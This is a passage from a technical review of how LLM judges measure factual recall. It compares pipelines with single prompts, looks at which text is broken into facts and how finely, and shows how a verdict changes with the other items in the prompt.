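Candidate selection can only lose matches, not add them, because the model must still approve each candidate that passes the filters. The causes of the losses differed by dataset. On QAMPARI, the generated facts were long and the reference facts short, and the extra words lowered their similarity. On RoMQA, the filters missed matches that involved alternative scientific names or references made up of disconnected fragments. On ExpertQA, they missed matches that used uncommon professional terms for the same idea.

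The loss rate of 2% to 4% is uncertain because the sample is small. A rate of 4% is two cases out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The sample also favours the filters, because the hard set doesn't seem to include paraphrases so distant that every method misses them, and a filter would lose matches like these.

The choice of model mattered more than the filters did. Gemini accepted facts that lacked a required year, general categories in place of specific answers, and vague statements in place of technical details. Qwen accepted far fewer bad matches but rejected valid paraphrases and specialist synonyms, and sometimes penalised a generated fact for containing extra relevant information. Splitting the task into stages removes self-mapping, because an entailment prompt contains only one reference fact and candidates from the generated answer. But a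 lenient model can still accept a topical match, as Gemini did in more than a quarter of the hard cases even when the prompt contained only a few facts.

### Who decided which matches were real

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B labeled the 900 and 300 cases. Its labels were first checked against human judgments on 80 pairs from QAMPARI and 80 from ExpertQA, but none from RoMQA. The paper's own authors made the human judgments, spending three to four minutes on each pair.

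Llama agreed with the human majority at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 on QAMPARI and 0.82 on ExpertQA. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.83 and 0.85, so Llama matched the majority about as well as the annotators matched each other. If real and false matches were roughly equal in number, Llama's kappas correspond to five to seven disagreements with the majority in each set of 80 pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 32B agreed with the majority less, with kappas between 0.72 and 0.77.

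This is reasonable support for the labels, and Llama had no other role in the experiment. Qwen, another of the three candidate labellers, also ran one version of the pipeline, although the paper says it had no other role. That doesn't affect the scores, because the labels came from Llama. A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't describe a rule for labelling self-mapped pairs. These pairs need their own rule because a labeller given the same sentence twice will call it a match.

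The pairs on which the human majority and the model majority disagreed are instructive. In most of them the people accepted a match that the models rejected:

- A generated answer described where the town of Pittston lies but left out Luzerne County, which the reference fact named.
- A reference fact credited Finneas O'Connell as producer of Billie Eilish's "Bad Guy". The answer described his general role in her music videos and didn't mention that credit.
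- A reference fact on economics concerned investment inflows and job creation, while the answer discussed lost market access and uncertainty.
- A reference fact on professional ethics had two parts, communicating value conflicts and explaining the basis of one's ideals. The answer covered only the first.

In two other cases, some of the models accepted a match that the human annotators rejected because they wanted a more explicit link. In the first, the models matched a description of the municipality of Apuí to the Apuí Mosaic, a conservation area. In the second, they matched a statement that South Africa's Labour Relations Act covers only legal employment to the claim that certain illegally employed workers may be unable to claim compensation for dismissal.

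Ardestani and colleagues conclude that the models followed the instructions strictly while people were more flexible. Under the usual definition of entailment, the models were right about the song and about the ethics fact, which is half-covered like the Coltrane fact. The people were judging whether the answer conveyed the main point. A strict model's labels therefore reject some matches that a human assessor would accept. This hardly matters on the list datasets, where the pipeline's lead is very large and the main error is matching a sentence to itself. On ExpertQA, where the lead is 0.11 and the typical error is a match on a related topic, more lenient labels could change the size of the gap and perhaps reverse it.

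### Is the single prompt at fault, or this particular one?

Ardestani and colleagues attribute the baseline's errors to context overload, meaning that the model loses track when it is given too many facts. Their experiment doesn't vary the number of facts, so it can't show this. The prompts weren't especially long either. Both list datasets had about 11 reference facts per question, calculated by dividing the totals by the number of questions. RoMQA questions have 108 correct answers on average, so most of those answers apparently weren't used in the experiment.

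A simpler possible explanation for self-mapping is that the prompt allowed it. If reference facts have identifiers such as R1 and generated facts have identifiers such as G1, a few lines of code can discard any link from one reference fact to another. The paper doesn't mention identifiers or a check of this kind, and the wording of the prompt is in a code repository rather than in the paper. If self-mapping caused all the lone matches, discarding them would raise the single prompt's precision from 0.36 to roughly 0.75 or more on QAMPARI, and from 0.23 to about 0.65 or more on RoMQA. The pipeline with Gemini had 0.78 and 0.69. These estimates are optimistic because some lone matches were links to the wrong generated fact, and the paper doesn't count the two errors separately. Still, the check might have closed much of the gap in precision.

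The JANUS judge's result, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. The judge used separate identifiers for facts and sentences and reached a match precision of 0.96, though it had only six source facts to link.

The paper also reports more tuning for the pipeline than for the single prompt. Ardestani and colleagues tried a range of settings for each pipeline component on 50 samples from every dataset, and the paper doesn't say whether they kept these samples out of the test. It describes only one version of the single prompt and no attempts to improve it. They also didn't remove one stage at a time to find out what helped, so the gain could come from the filters, from the shorter prompts, or just from hiding the other reference facts from the model.

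The result may also reflect the age of the model, since Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small, cheap model from 2024. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if two records describe the same entity, found that F1 rose from 92–94% for models from early 2023 to 98–99% for those from late 2025. The models judged one pair at a time, as they do in the pipeline's entailment check, so newer models would improve that check too. GPT-4o, also from 2024, had the top score in that test, so a stronger model from the same year might have changed the LongRecall result.

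### Evidence from other comparisons

No one appears to have published a repeat of the LongRecall comparison with 2026 models. The nearest test is from database research. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators*, Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 link entries from two tables, for example to find the same company under two names. They compared a single prompt containing both sets of entries with a separate prompt for each pair.

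The single prompt did better than pair-by-pair matching in eight of nine comparisons. With GPT-5, its F1 was 0.96 for whole rows and 0.84 for single cells, while pair-by-pair matching scored 0.83 and 0.80. The single prompt was also about forty times cheaper for cells. The exception was Qwen3-Max on rows, where the single prompt scored 0.74 and pair-by-pair matching scored 0.86. Su and colleagues attribute the advantage to the model being able to compare candidates. If it sees only "Jon Moeller" and "Jon R. Moeller", it may reject the pair because of the extra initial, but with the whole list it can tell that no other entry is closer.

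These results did not show many false links. With a single prompt, GPT-5's precision on rows was 0.98. But table entries are shorter and more uniform than the facts in an essay, and the task was to find equivalent items, whereas a generated fact can entail a reference fact without being equivalent to it. Checking every pair is also a weaker alternative to the single prompt than LongRecall, which filters first and can show the model several candidates together. A third design in the same study, which compares one entry with the whole other list, is closer to LongRecall's multiple-choice prompt. It did better than the single prompt on rows for two of the three models and worse in every other comparison.

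Su and colleagues found that when GPT-5 had to filter a table or fill in a column, single prompts worked well with fewer than 100 rows but broke down somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 rows, producing malformed output. They attributed this to diluted attention, which resembles the overload explanation for LongRecall. But the failures began with far more items than eleven reference facts.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, study a task closer to the original and get nearly the opposite result. They compare three methods. The simplest puts the question, the background texts and the generated answer in one prompt and asks for two lists, the facts the answer covers and the facts it leaves out. The second is a pipeline that extracts facts, drops irrelevant ones and checks entailment between pairs. The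 third turns the texts into questions and compares the answers found in each text. The entailment pipeline performed worst with all five open models they tested.

They then checked 50 outputs of each method by hand. The single prompt's output was fully correct in 88% of cases, the question-based pipeline's in 66% and the entailment pipeline's in 48%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference. Each method ran on the model that suited it best, so the methods weren't all compared on the same model. The pipelines also produce longer lists of smaller facts, which have more chances to contain an error. If each verdict is right 95% of the time, a list of 5 facts is fully correct in 77% of cases and a list of 15 in only 46%.

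The result doesn't directly contradict LongRecall. The single prompt that Dejl and colleagues used never had to link two given lists, so self-mapping in the strict sense could not occur. Their entailment pipeline showed the model two isolated statements at a time, and they suspect that the missing context caused its errors. LongRecall also omits the surrounding text, but its multiple-choice prompt at least lets the model compare candidates. Whether a pipeline beats a single prompt evidently depends on the particular pipeline and prompt.

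A third study, *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), favours stages, at least for short items. It tests whether models can answer questions with complete lists. Code first pairs generated items with reference items one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest total word overlap. A language model then judges each pair separately. In a check of 3,313 items, the pairing was right 99.7% of the time, and the final verdicts agreed with human verdicts on 92.8% of items, with a kappa of 0.79. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran say that judging the whole list at once correlated poorly with human evaluation, because a judge tends to accept a list if most items look plausible. The main text gives no figure for that comparison.

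Pairing by word overlap works here because the items are names, dates and titles, which are hard to paraphrase. It would still pair each jazz reference fact with the right sentence, because the four topics hardly overlap. It would be less reliable on expert prose, where wording varies and topics overlap. A one-to-one pairing also can't record that two sentences together cover one fact.

The best evidence that length hurts a single prompt in completeness checking comes from Dejl and colleagues' own results. On ConflictBank, a dataset with long background texts, their single prompt did worse than the question-based pipeline with three of the five models. They examined some of the failures of one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, and found that it sometimes didn't recognise the same fact in different words. Those errors are missed matches, whereas the LongRecall baseline mostly produced false matches.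 The single prompt's average score also varied about five times as much across the five models as the question-based pipeline's did.

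## Which text to break into facts, and when breaking it up helps

LongRecall breaks both texts into facts before matching them. A judge that works in a single call may break up only one. It can list the reference facts and look for each in the generated answer, or list the answer's facts and look for each in the reference. Researchers call both decomposition, but the first measures completeness, while the second measures how much of the answer the reference supports, which is a form of precision.

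Suppose the jazz answer had stopped after its sentences about Ellington and Armstrong. A judge that lists the answer's facts would find both of them in the reference and would not detect that Evans and Coltrane are missing. A judge that lists the reference's facts would check four, and would find that the answer lacks the two about Evans and Coltrane.

### Four prompts for one verdict

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much this choice matters. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, which is the text under evaluation. It returns one of three labels for the whole candidate: supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang wrote four prompts that differ in what the judge has to break up:

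- **The candidate.** The judge lists the candidate's claims and looks for support for each in the reference.
- **The reference.** The judge lists the reference's claims and checks whether the candidate covers each.
- **Both.** The judge makes both lists and checks them in both directions.
- **Neither.** The judge applies a rubric that names correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and the prompt forbids it to split the answer into claims. Zhang calls this prompt holistic, and it produces a whole-answer verdict.

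Each prompt takes one call. The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two candidate answers per question. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference, which Zhang labelled supported. For ASQA, which has ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several readings, the second candidate answered only the first half of those readings. For QAMPARI, it was the first half of the reference list. Zhang labelled both kinds of half-answer partially supported. For TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions, the second candidate was a wrong answer, which Zhang labelled unsupported.

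The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the average number of tokens per call. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and the count is a rough measure of cost.

| What the judge broke up | ASQA | Tokens | QAMPARI | Tokens | TruthfulQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 0.565 | 475 | 0.9275 | 676 | 0.9775 | 285 |
| Reference | 0.9325 | 526 | 0.995 | 701 | 0.9725 | 286 |
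| Both | 0.8025 | 701 | 0.9875 | 981 | 0.98 | 378 |
| Neither | 0.72 | 410 | 0.9975 | 420 | 0.9675 | 292 |

On ASQA, a judge that called everything supported would score 0.5, because half of the candidates are copies. GPT-4.1 did little better when it listed the candidate's claims. With that prompt, it recognised only 16% of the half-answers as partial, compared with 46.5% with the rubric, 61% with both lists and 87% when it listed the reference's claims. The four prompts ranked in the same order with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Listing the reference's claims instead of the candidate's raised Opus's score from 0.7775 to 0.975 and Gemini's from 0.55 to 0.8675.

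One ASQA question is about when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the start of construction and 26 October 1928 for the start of work on the arch. The candidate gives only the first date. Opus rated the candidate as supported when it listed the candidate's claims, and as partially supported when it listed the reference's claims or used the rubric.

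Listing the candidate's claims handicaps the judge, but the judge can still notice omissions because the whole reference is in its prompt. GPT-4.1 recognised 86.5% of the half-answers this way on QAMPARI, where the reference is a list of names and it is easy to see that half are missing. Omissions are harder to notice in ASQA's prose. Listing the reference's claims used 67% more tokens on QAMPARI for no gain, because the rubric was already almost perfect there. On ASQA, it used 28% more tokens and raised accuracy by 21 points.

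TruthfulQA tests for false claims rather than omissions, and listing the candidate's claims worked well on it. All four judges tested with both prompts, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did slightly better with the candidate's claims than with the rubric, though the difference was too small to be conclusive for Opus and GPT-4.1. One question is which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer is "the right side". Opus rated this partially supported under the rubric, but correctly rated it unsupported when it listed the claims in either the reference or the candidate answer.

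### How the lists affect the verdict

Zhang's prompts ask for the verdict first and the lists afterwards, and GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before it replies, so the judge can't look back at the lists before deciding. The instruction to write them therefore probably helps by directing the model to go through one text or the other.

A small side test supports this. Zhang kept the rubric but asked the judge to fill in the candidate prompt's fields, such as "supported claims" and "unsupported claims". On 50 ASQA candidates, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.80 for Opus and from 0.72 to 0.62 for GPT-4.1. The lower scores are close to the 0.78 and 0.58 that the models got when they listed the candidate's claims. The drops amount to four candidates for Opus and five for GPT-4.1, so the result is only suggestive.

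The low scores may also come from a misunderstanding about the label. None of the prompts includes a rule that an omission makes an answer only partially supported. A judge that answers "supported" because every claim in the candidate appears in the reference is using the word in its ordinary sense. Zhang tried asking for "factual accuracy and completeness" in the candidate prompt, but Opus still scored 0.78 on the small ASQA sample. That version doesn't define the labels either. A one-line rule about omissions might have helped, but Zhang didn't test one.

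The same gap may explain why making both lists didn't combine their strengths. If all the candidate's claims are supported but some of the reference's claims are missing, the two lists lead to different labels, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them.

An evaluator who wants factual recall can avoid the problem by ignoring the judge's verdict. If the judge lists which reference facts are covered and which are missing, code can compute the share covered. Zhang scored only the verdicts, so the experiment doesn't measure how accurate those lists were.

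### Correct answers and complete answers

The experiment leaves out the hardest part of matching. Every supported candidate is a verbatim copy of the reference, so a judge can accept a complete answer without recognising, for example, that Satchmo is Armstrong. Accuracy on the copies was at least 94% with all four prompts. The ASQA half-answers also look different from the copies, because each is a sub-question followed by a short answer. A judge might tell them apart by their form without comparing any facts.

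The labels are strict as well. Zhang relabelled 60 candidates by hand, 20 from each dataset, and disagreed with the original label on nine. All nine were ASQA half-answers that Zhang considered supported. Since the sample had only ten of these, Zhang accepted nine half-answers out of ten. The new labels reversed the order of the prompts for all three judges:

| Correct out of 60 | Original labels | Author's labels |
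|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, candidate | 49 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1, neither | 50 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1, reference | 56 | 51 |
| Opus 4.6, candidate | 53 | 54 |
| Opus 4.6, neither | 55 | 52 |
| Opus 4.6, reference | 59 | 50 |
| Gemini, candidate | 48 | 55 |
| Gemini, neither | 50 | 53 |
| Gemini, reference | 55 | 52 |

This is one person's opinion of a few candidates, and Zhang may have seen the judges' verdicts before labelling. Also, Zhang was judging whether the answers were correct, and an incomplete answer can be correct, so the original labels are more suitable for measuring completeness.

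Still, some of the nine cases show a problem with listing everything in the reference. One question asks when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The candidate gives the right date, 6 December 1865. The reference also gives the date the amendment was passed, which the question doesn't ask for. A judge that lists the reference's claims counts that second date as missing. In the TREC evaluations, an assessor could have marked it as an okay nugget, and leaving it out would not have lowered the score. How well it works to list the reference's claims therefore depends on how clearly the reference separates the facts an answer needs from incidental ones.

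Answers written by models gave a similar result. Opus and Sonnet each answered 50 ASQA questions, and the judges assessed the 100 answers. When the judges listed the reference's claims, GPT-4.1 accepted only 23% of the answers as fully supported, Opus 19% and Gemini 36%. Nobody had checked whether the answers covered the reference, so the judges may have been right to reject most of them. Zhang also cut the answers short to make incomplete ones, but the cutting program left 25 of the 100 unchanged except for an extra full stop. So these answers can't be used to tell which prompt is best.

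### Changing the reference

Zhang also tested how much the judges relied on the reference, using Opus and GPT-4.1 with the candidate prompt and the rubric. In the truncation test, a program cut each reference after its first sentence, but the labels were not updated. Accuracy on 50 ASQA candidates fell by 20 to 24 points. This is roughly as expected if judges follow the reference they receive, since an answer that covers half of a long reference may cover all of a short one. Accuracy on TruthfulQA did not change, probably because most of its references were already a single sentence.

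The swap test gave each candidate the reference from another example. This changed 34% to 50% of the verdicts on ASQA and at most 5% on TruthfulQA. Zhang concludes that ASQA verdicts depend heavily on the reference, but both figures are lower than one would expect. An unrelated reference supports nothing, so nearly all the ASQA verdicts and the half of the TruthfulQA verdicts that had been "supported" should have become "unsupported".

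When Zhang removed the TruthfulQA references altogether, accuracy dropped from above 0.9 to between 0.55 and 0.75, so the judges needed the references and weren't relying only on their own knowledge. The swap itself may also have been flawed. The two candidates for a question share one reference, so if the program took each replacement from the next row of the data, the first candidate of each pair would have kept its own reference. About half of the ASQA verdicts and almost none of the TruthfulQA verdicts would then change, which is close to the reported result. The paper doesn't specify how the other example was chosen, so the swap test is weak evidence either way.

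### Other comparisons of whole and divided judging

Three more studies compare judging a text as a whole with judging it in parts. Dejl and colleagues, whose single prompt beat their entailment pipeline, studied completeness directly. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) evaluated answers to legal questions. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) evaluated reports by research agents, AI systems that search for information and write up what they find. The studies reach different conclusions, partly because they mean different things by "whole" and "part".

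| Study | Judging the whole | Judging the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Dejl and colleagues | One call that lists the covered and missing facts | A pipeline that extracts facts or questions and compares them in steps |
| Yu and colleagues | One grade from 0 to 4 for the answer | A verdict on each required point and on each claim in the answer |
| Wang and colleagues | One assessment of a full report or a full record of the agent's work | Assessments of single passages or steps |

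Dejl and colleagues' end-to-end prompt has the judge list omissions, so it resembles Zhang's reference prompt more than Zhang's rubric. Its success fits Zhang's ASQA result that a judge finds omissions when the prompt makes it look for them.

The best end-to-end judge, Llama 4, scored 0.85 on average across two datasets, and the best question-based pipeline scored 0.81 with gpt-oss-20b. The test behind these scores is rather coarse. On one dataset, WikiContradict, people had labelled whether a response drew on both, one or neither of two conflicting passages. A completeness score passed if it was exactly 1 when the response drew on both, exactly 0 when it drew on neither, and anything in between when it drew on one. So a method failed if it found 14 of 15 facts in a complete response, but passed if it gave a half-complete response 0.1. The test therefore favours the end-to-end prompt, because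 it produces shorter lists.

DeCE, the method Yu and colleagues propose, breaks up both texts but scores recall and precision separately. Lawyers had written reference answers to 224 questions and had separated the required information from helpful extras. A model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turns the required part into criteria, about four per question, and checks whether the generated answer satisfies each, which gives recall. For precision, the model lists the claims in the generated answer and checks them against the full reference answer. Only the required part counts towards recall, so DeCE avoids the problem with the 13th Amendment, as long as a lawyer has sorted the material first. Experts reviewed the 979 criteria and left 87% unchanged.

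To compare DeCE with other methods, Yu and colleagues combined precision P and recall R into a score that gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

An answer with perfect precision and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.56, and an answer with those values reversed scores 0.83. Over 100 answers, DeCE's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with scores from legal experts. A single grade from the same model had a correlation of 0.35. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.)

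The difference is large mostly because each method agreed best with experts who had judged in the same way. The experts' scores in this comparison were also F2 scores, built from their own verdicts on precision and on whether each answer satisfied the criteria. The experts had separately graded GPT-4o's answers as wholes, from 0 to 4. Against those grades the order reversed, with a correlation of 0.59 for the single grade and 0.46 for DeCE.

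Dividing the text was also not enough by itself. RAGChecker, an earlier method, splits both texts into claims, checks them in both directions and gives every claim in the reference answer the same weight. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.38 with the experts' F2 scores. DeCE may have had a further advantage if the experts worked from the criteria it had generated, which the description of the experiment suggests but doesn't state. The most relevant figure for judging completeness is the correlation between a method's recall and the experts' recall, which was 0.80 for DeCE and 0.39 for RAGChecker.

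Wang and colleagues' test is further from fact matching because their judges had no list of reference facts. A language model inserted one error into a research report or the record of an agent's steps, and people confirmed the error. The judge succeeded if it scored the original strictly higher than the version with the error. Judging in parts did better in all 16 comparisons, which covered four models, reports and records, and prompts with and without a rubric. With a rubric, the success rate on reports rose from 38% to 55% for GPT-5.4 and from 32.5% to 57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

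A coin toss would succeed half the time, so even the higher figures are poor. Rates can fall far below 50% because a tie counts as a failure, and a judge that grades long reports on a short scale will often give both versions the same grade. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding up more scores, which makes ties rarer, rather than from noticing more errors. Some kinds of error were exceptions. Judging in parts was better at catching omitted evidence and incomplete coverage, while judging the whole was better at catching reports that had drifted off the topic, because no single passage showed the drift.

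These results support making the judge go through the reference item by item when it measures completeness. They don't show that it needs a separate step or a separate call for each item.

### How large a fact should be

How finely an evaluator divides the text affects the score. In the jazz example, the answer covers two of four reference facts. If the evaluator divided the same answer key more finely, the Coltrane fact would become one fact per album. The Armstrong fact would become "Louis Armstrong made the Hot Five recordings" and "the Hot Five recordings took place in Chicago", and the Ellington fact would likewise split into the broadcasts and their location.

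| Division of the answer key | Facts covered | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Four facts, as before | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Coltrane fact divided | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Armstrong and Ellington facts divided too | 5 of 7 | 0.71 |
| All four facts divided | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |

Every verdict in the table is correct, and the answer stays the same. Recall changes because dividing a fact gives its content more weight, which raises recall if the answer covers that fact and lowers it if the fact is missing.

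The last row also introduces a new risk. The Evans fact becomes "Bill Evans played piano" and "Bill Evans played in Miles Davis's band". The answer states that Bill Evans played saxophone in Miles Davis's band, which seems to cover the second fact. Only the word "piano" showed that the answer key referred to the other Bill Evans, and that word is now in a separate fact. If the judge accepts the match, recall rises to 6/8, or 0.75.

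An advantage of fine division is that it removes most half-covered facts, so the judge has fewer borderline cases to settle. The experts who reviewed DeCE's criteria split a criterion that asked for both statutory requirements and supporting case law into two, so that an answer with only one of them could get credit for it. Dejl and colleagues also split joined statements in their entailment pipeline. Their pipeline needs this step because it counts a reference statement as covered only if a single statement from the answer entails it, directly or through a chain of other statements.

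*The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, concludes that neither extreme is ideal, because the smallest facts lose the context that gives them their meaning. It draws on earlier work on "molecular facts", which are somewhat larger than the minimum so that they make sense alone. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), also on fact-checking, a statement reports that a Facebook post dates 11 photographs to the 1918 flu pandemic. FActScore, a widely used method that splits a text into very small facts and checks each one, turned this into two statements that weakened the link to the post, so a claim about what somebody posted starts to look like a claim about the photographs.

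The choice of method can change scores substantially. Dejl and colleagues had five models answer 500 questions from a Reddit forum and scored the answers with their two better methods. The question-based pipeline gave gpt-oss-120b a completeness score of 0.71 and Qwen 2.5 72B a score of 0.66, while the end-to-end prompt gave them 0.83 and 0.73. Dejl and colleagues think the pipeline's scores are lower because it divides the background texts more finely and so includes more details that an answer can omit. Both methods still ranked gpt-oss-120b first and Qwen last.

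Different splitting methods also produce different numbers of facts from the same text. According to *DnDScore* (2024), one method extracted an average of 77.7 statements from texts by GPT-4, and another extracted 61.8 from the same texts. If an evaluator splits a prose text to get the reference facts, the denominator of factual recall varies just as much. Earlier research cited in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the way a text is split changes the results of checking it, and that splitting doesn't reliably improve those results across texts of different lengths and checkers of different strength.

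More detailed instructions may not solve this. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote guidelines for extracting facts from German administrative documents and revised them several times. Seven language models then applied the guidelines to 800 documents, and two people independently applied them to three documents. Agreement still varied widely between the two people, among the models, and between the people and the models. They differed most over sentences with "and" or "if". For example, "The dog was brown and very tall" could be one fact or two. The models also merged separate facts and dropped conditions, which is worse than splitting facts differently. For example, a rule that applies "if you are under 18" becomes false for most people without that condition.

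Another approach is to prescribe the form of a fact. *TriQua* (2026) prompts the model to write simple facts as relation triplets, such as (Louis Armstrong, made, the Hot Five recordings). The model may use the question for context but must not extract facts from it, except that it may use words from the question to complete an answer too short to be a fact, such as a bare name. A fixed form makes facts more uniform in size, but someone still has to decide how to handle extra details such as "in Chicago".

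When two systems answer the same question, the simplest protection is to use one fixed list of reference facts for both. Their scores will still depend on how finely the list divides the subject, but in the same way for both systems.

### True facts in a misleading order

Even a well-chosen list of separate facts leaves out the relations between them. Suppose an answer states that John Coltrane recorded *A Love Supreme* and then, after its success, left Miles Davis's band. He had left the band more than four years before the recording. If the answer key contains the recording and the departure as two facts, the answer covers both and gets full recall, even though it puts them in the wrong order.

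Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from such cases. They took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, had GPT-4o-mini break each summary into events, and shuffled the events. The model then wrote the shuffled events as a fluent story in which each seemed to follow from the one before. In one example, Amy goes out with another man after her boyfriend Mike is violent and they separate. In the rearranged version, every event is still true, but the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence.

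A good judge should give the true summary a higher score than the rearranged one. Zheng and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true summary outscores a randomly chosen rearranged one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, reached 50.45%, almost no better than guessing. The same model reached 64.23% when it read the whole summary and gave it one score.

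The whole-text judge scored 69% when 80% to 90% of event pairs were in the wrong order, but 59% when only 5% to 15% were. FActScore stayed near 50% throughout, because shuffling true statements leaves each of them true. Two methods that check whole sentences instead of smaller facts scored between 52% and 57%. All of these judges are small or old, and current models would probably do better when they read the whole text. A better model can't help FActScore, because FActScore discards the order of events before it starts checking.

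Zheng and colleagues also built a method, DoveScore, that checks facts separately and then checks their order. It divides the facts in a text into events and descriptions. A model finds the share of events that are correct, S<sub>E</sub>, and the share of descriptions that are correct, S<sub>D</sub>. It then puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the text under evaluation. The order score S<sub>EO</sub> is 1 minus the share of event pairs that the two sequences arrange differently. If α is the share of all facts that are events, the final score is

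$$\alpha \cdot S_E \cdot S_{EO} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot S_D$$

For example, if a text contains eight events and two descriptions, all true, but puts half of the event pairs in the wrong order, FActScore would give it 1, while DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

With GPT-4o-mini, DoveScore reached 65.25%, almost 15 points above FActScore but only one point above the same model judging the whole text. Its main advantage over the whole-text judge is that it shows which facts are wrong or out of order.

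DoveScore measures precision, but an evaluator of completeness can also check relations by adding them to the answer key as reference facts, without changing the matching procedure. If the key also contains "Coltrane left Davis's band before he recorded *A Love Supreme*", the misleading answer no longer covers every fact in the key. This works only for relations that the author of the key thought to include. A key with 13 events has 78 pairs that an answer could put in the wrong order, and most of them don't matter.

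## How a verdict changes with the other facts in the prompt

When a judge checks several facts in one call, its verdict on one fact can depend on which other facts are in the prompt and on their order. The judge may therefore mark the same fact differently from one prompt to the next, even if every system is tested against the same list of reference facts. Researchers measured this in 2026 by keeping an item the same and changing what surrounded it. The effect can change a tenth or more of a judge's verdicts while accuracy stays almost the same, so it is easy to miss.

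### How one fact can influence the next

A language model writes its reply in small pieces, and each piece depends on the whole prompt and on everything the model has already written. Suppose a judge has labelled the first two jazz facts "support" and "support". When it picks a label for the Evans fact, its input includes the Ellington, Armstrong and Coltrane facts as well as the two earlier labels. If x is the text of all k facts and y<sub>t</sub> is the verdict on fact number t, the probability of the whole list of verdicts is

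$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Each verdict can depend on the text of all the facts in the prompt, and every verdict after the first can also depend on the earlier verdicts. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calls these two routes the text channel and the verdict channel. For example, a run of positive verdicts might make another more likely, or a fully covered fact might make a half-covered one look worse by comparison.

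A judge is *separable* if its verdict on an item doesn't depend on the other items in the prompt or on the item's position among them. Checking each fact in a separate call guarantees this. Checking several facts in one call to an ordinary language model doesn't guarantee it, even if the prompt tells the model to treat them independently. One of Xie and Alanwar's prompts stated that each answer "is graded on its own", but the verdicts still depended on the other answers.

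### The same answers in different batches

Xie and Alanwar tested separability on three tasks with 2,000 items each. In the task closest to fact matching, the judge compared each student's short answer to a science question with a reference answer and called it incorrect, partially correct or correct. The other two tasks were rating how harmful social-media comments are and predicting a customer's star rating from the text of a review. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone, then again in three different random batches of 25. To count changes, Xie and Alanwar reduced each rating to a yes-or-no decision, such as "correct" or "not correct".

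In one example, the reference answer is that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance, and the student wrote the same thing in slightly clumsy English. Qwen3-4B graded the answer correct when it was alone in the prompt and in one of three batches, but only partially correct in the other two. The model gave each of these grades a probability of at least 85%, so its confidence did not indicate that the grade would change with the batch.

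Any change to a prompt can alter a few verdicts, so Xie and Alanwar also made trivial changes for comparison. They renamed the items, reworded the instructions, and ran the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel. The table gives the range across the five models, using the trivial change that had the largest effect on each model.

| Task | Decisions changed by a new random batch | Decisions changed by a trivial edit |
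|---|---|---|
| Grading answers | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% |
| Rating harm | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% |
| Predicting stars | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |

The star ratings were stable because most reviews make it obvious whether the customer was happy. A near-verbatim match between facts should be similarly stable, while the verdict on a half-covered fact, such as the Coltrane one, is more likely to flip. But confident verdicts can change too. In the grading and harm tasks, the model's decisions changed between batches 14% to 38% of the time when it had been unsure after seeing the item alone, and 6% to 21% of the time when it had been sure.

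Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, did somewhat better on the same two tasks, but a new batch still changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. Even with only five items in the prompt, the original five models decided 9% to 16% of items differently than when they judged each item alone, compared with 12% to 23% for batches of fifty.

### Why accuracy hides the changes

On grading and harm, judging items in batches instead of alone barely affected how well the ratings agreed with human labels. The area under the ROC curve for telling items with a positive human label from those with a negative one changed by between −0.033 and +0.010.

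This is possible because a judge can make the same number of mistakes on different items. If e<sub>A</sub> and e<sub>B</sub> are the shares of decisions that two runs get wrong, and e<sub>AB</sub> is the share that both get wrong, then the share of decisions that differ between the runs is

$$e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}$$

If two runs each get 25% of the decisions wrong, they can differ on anywhere from none of the decisions, when they fail on the same items, to half of them, when they never fail on the same item.

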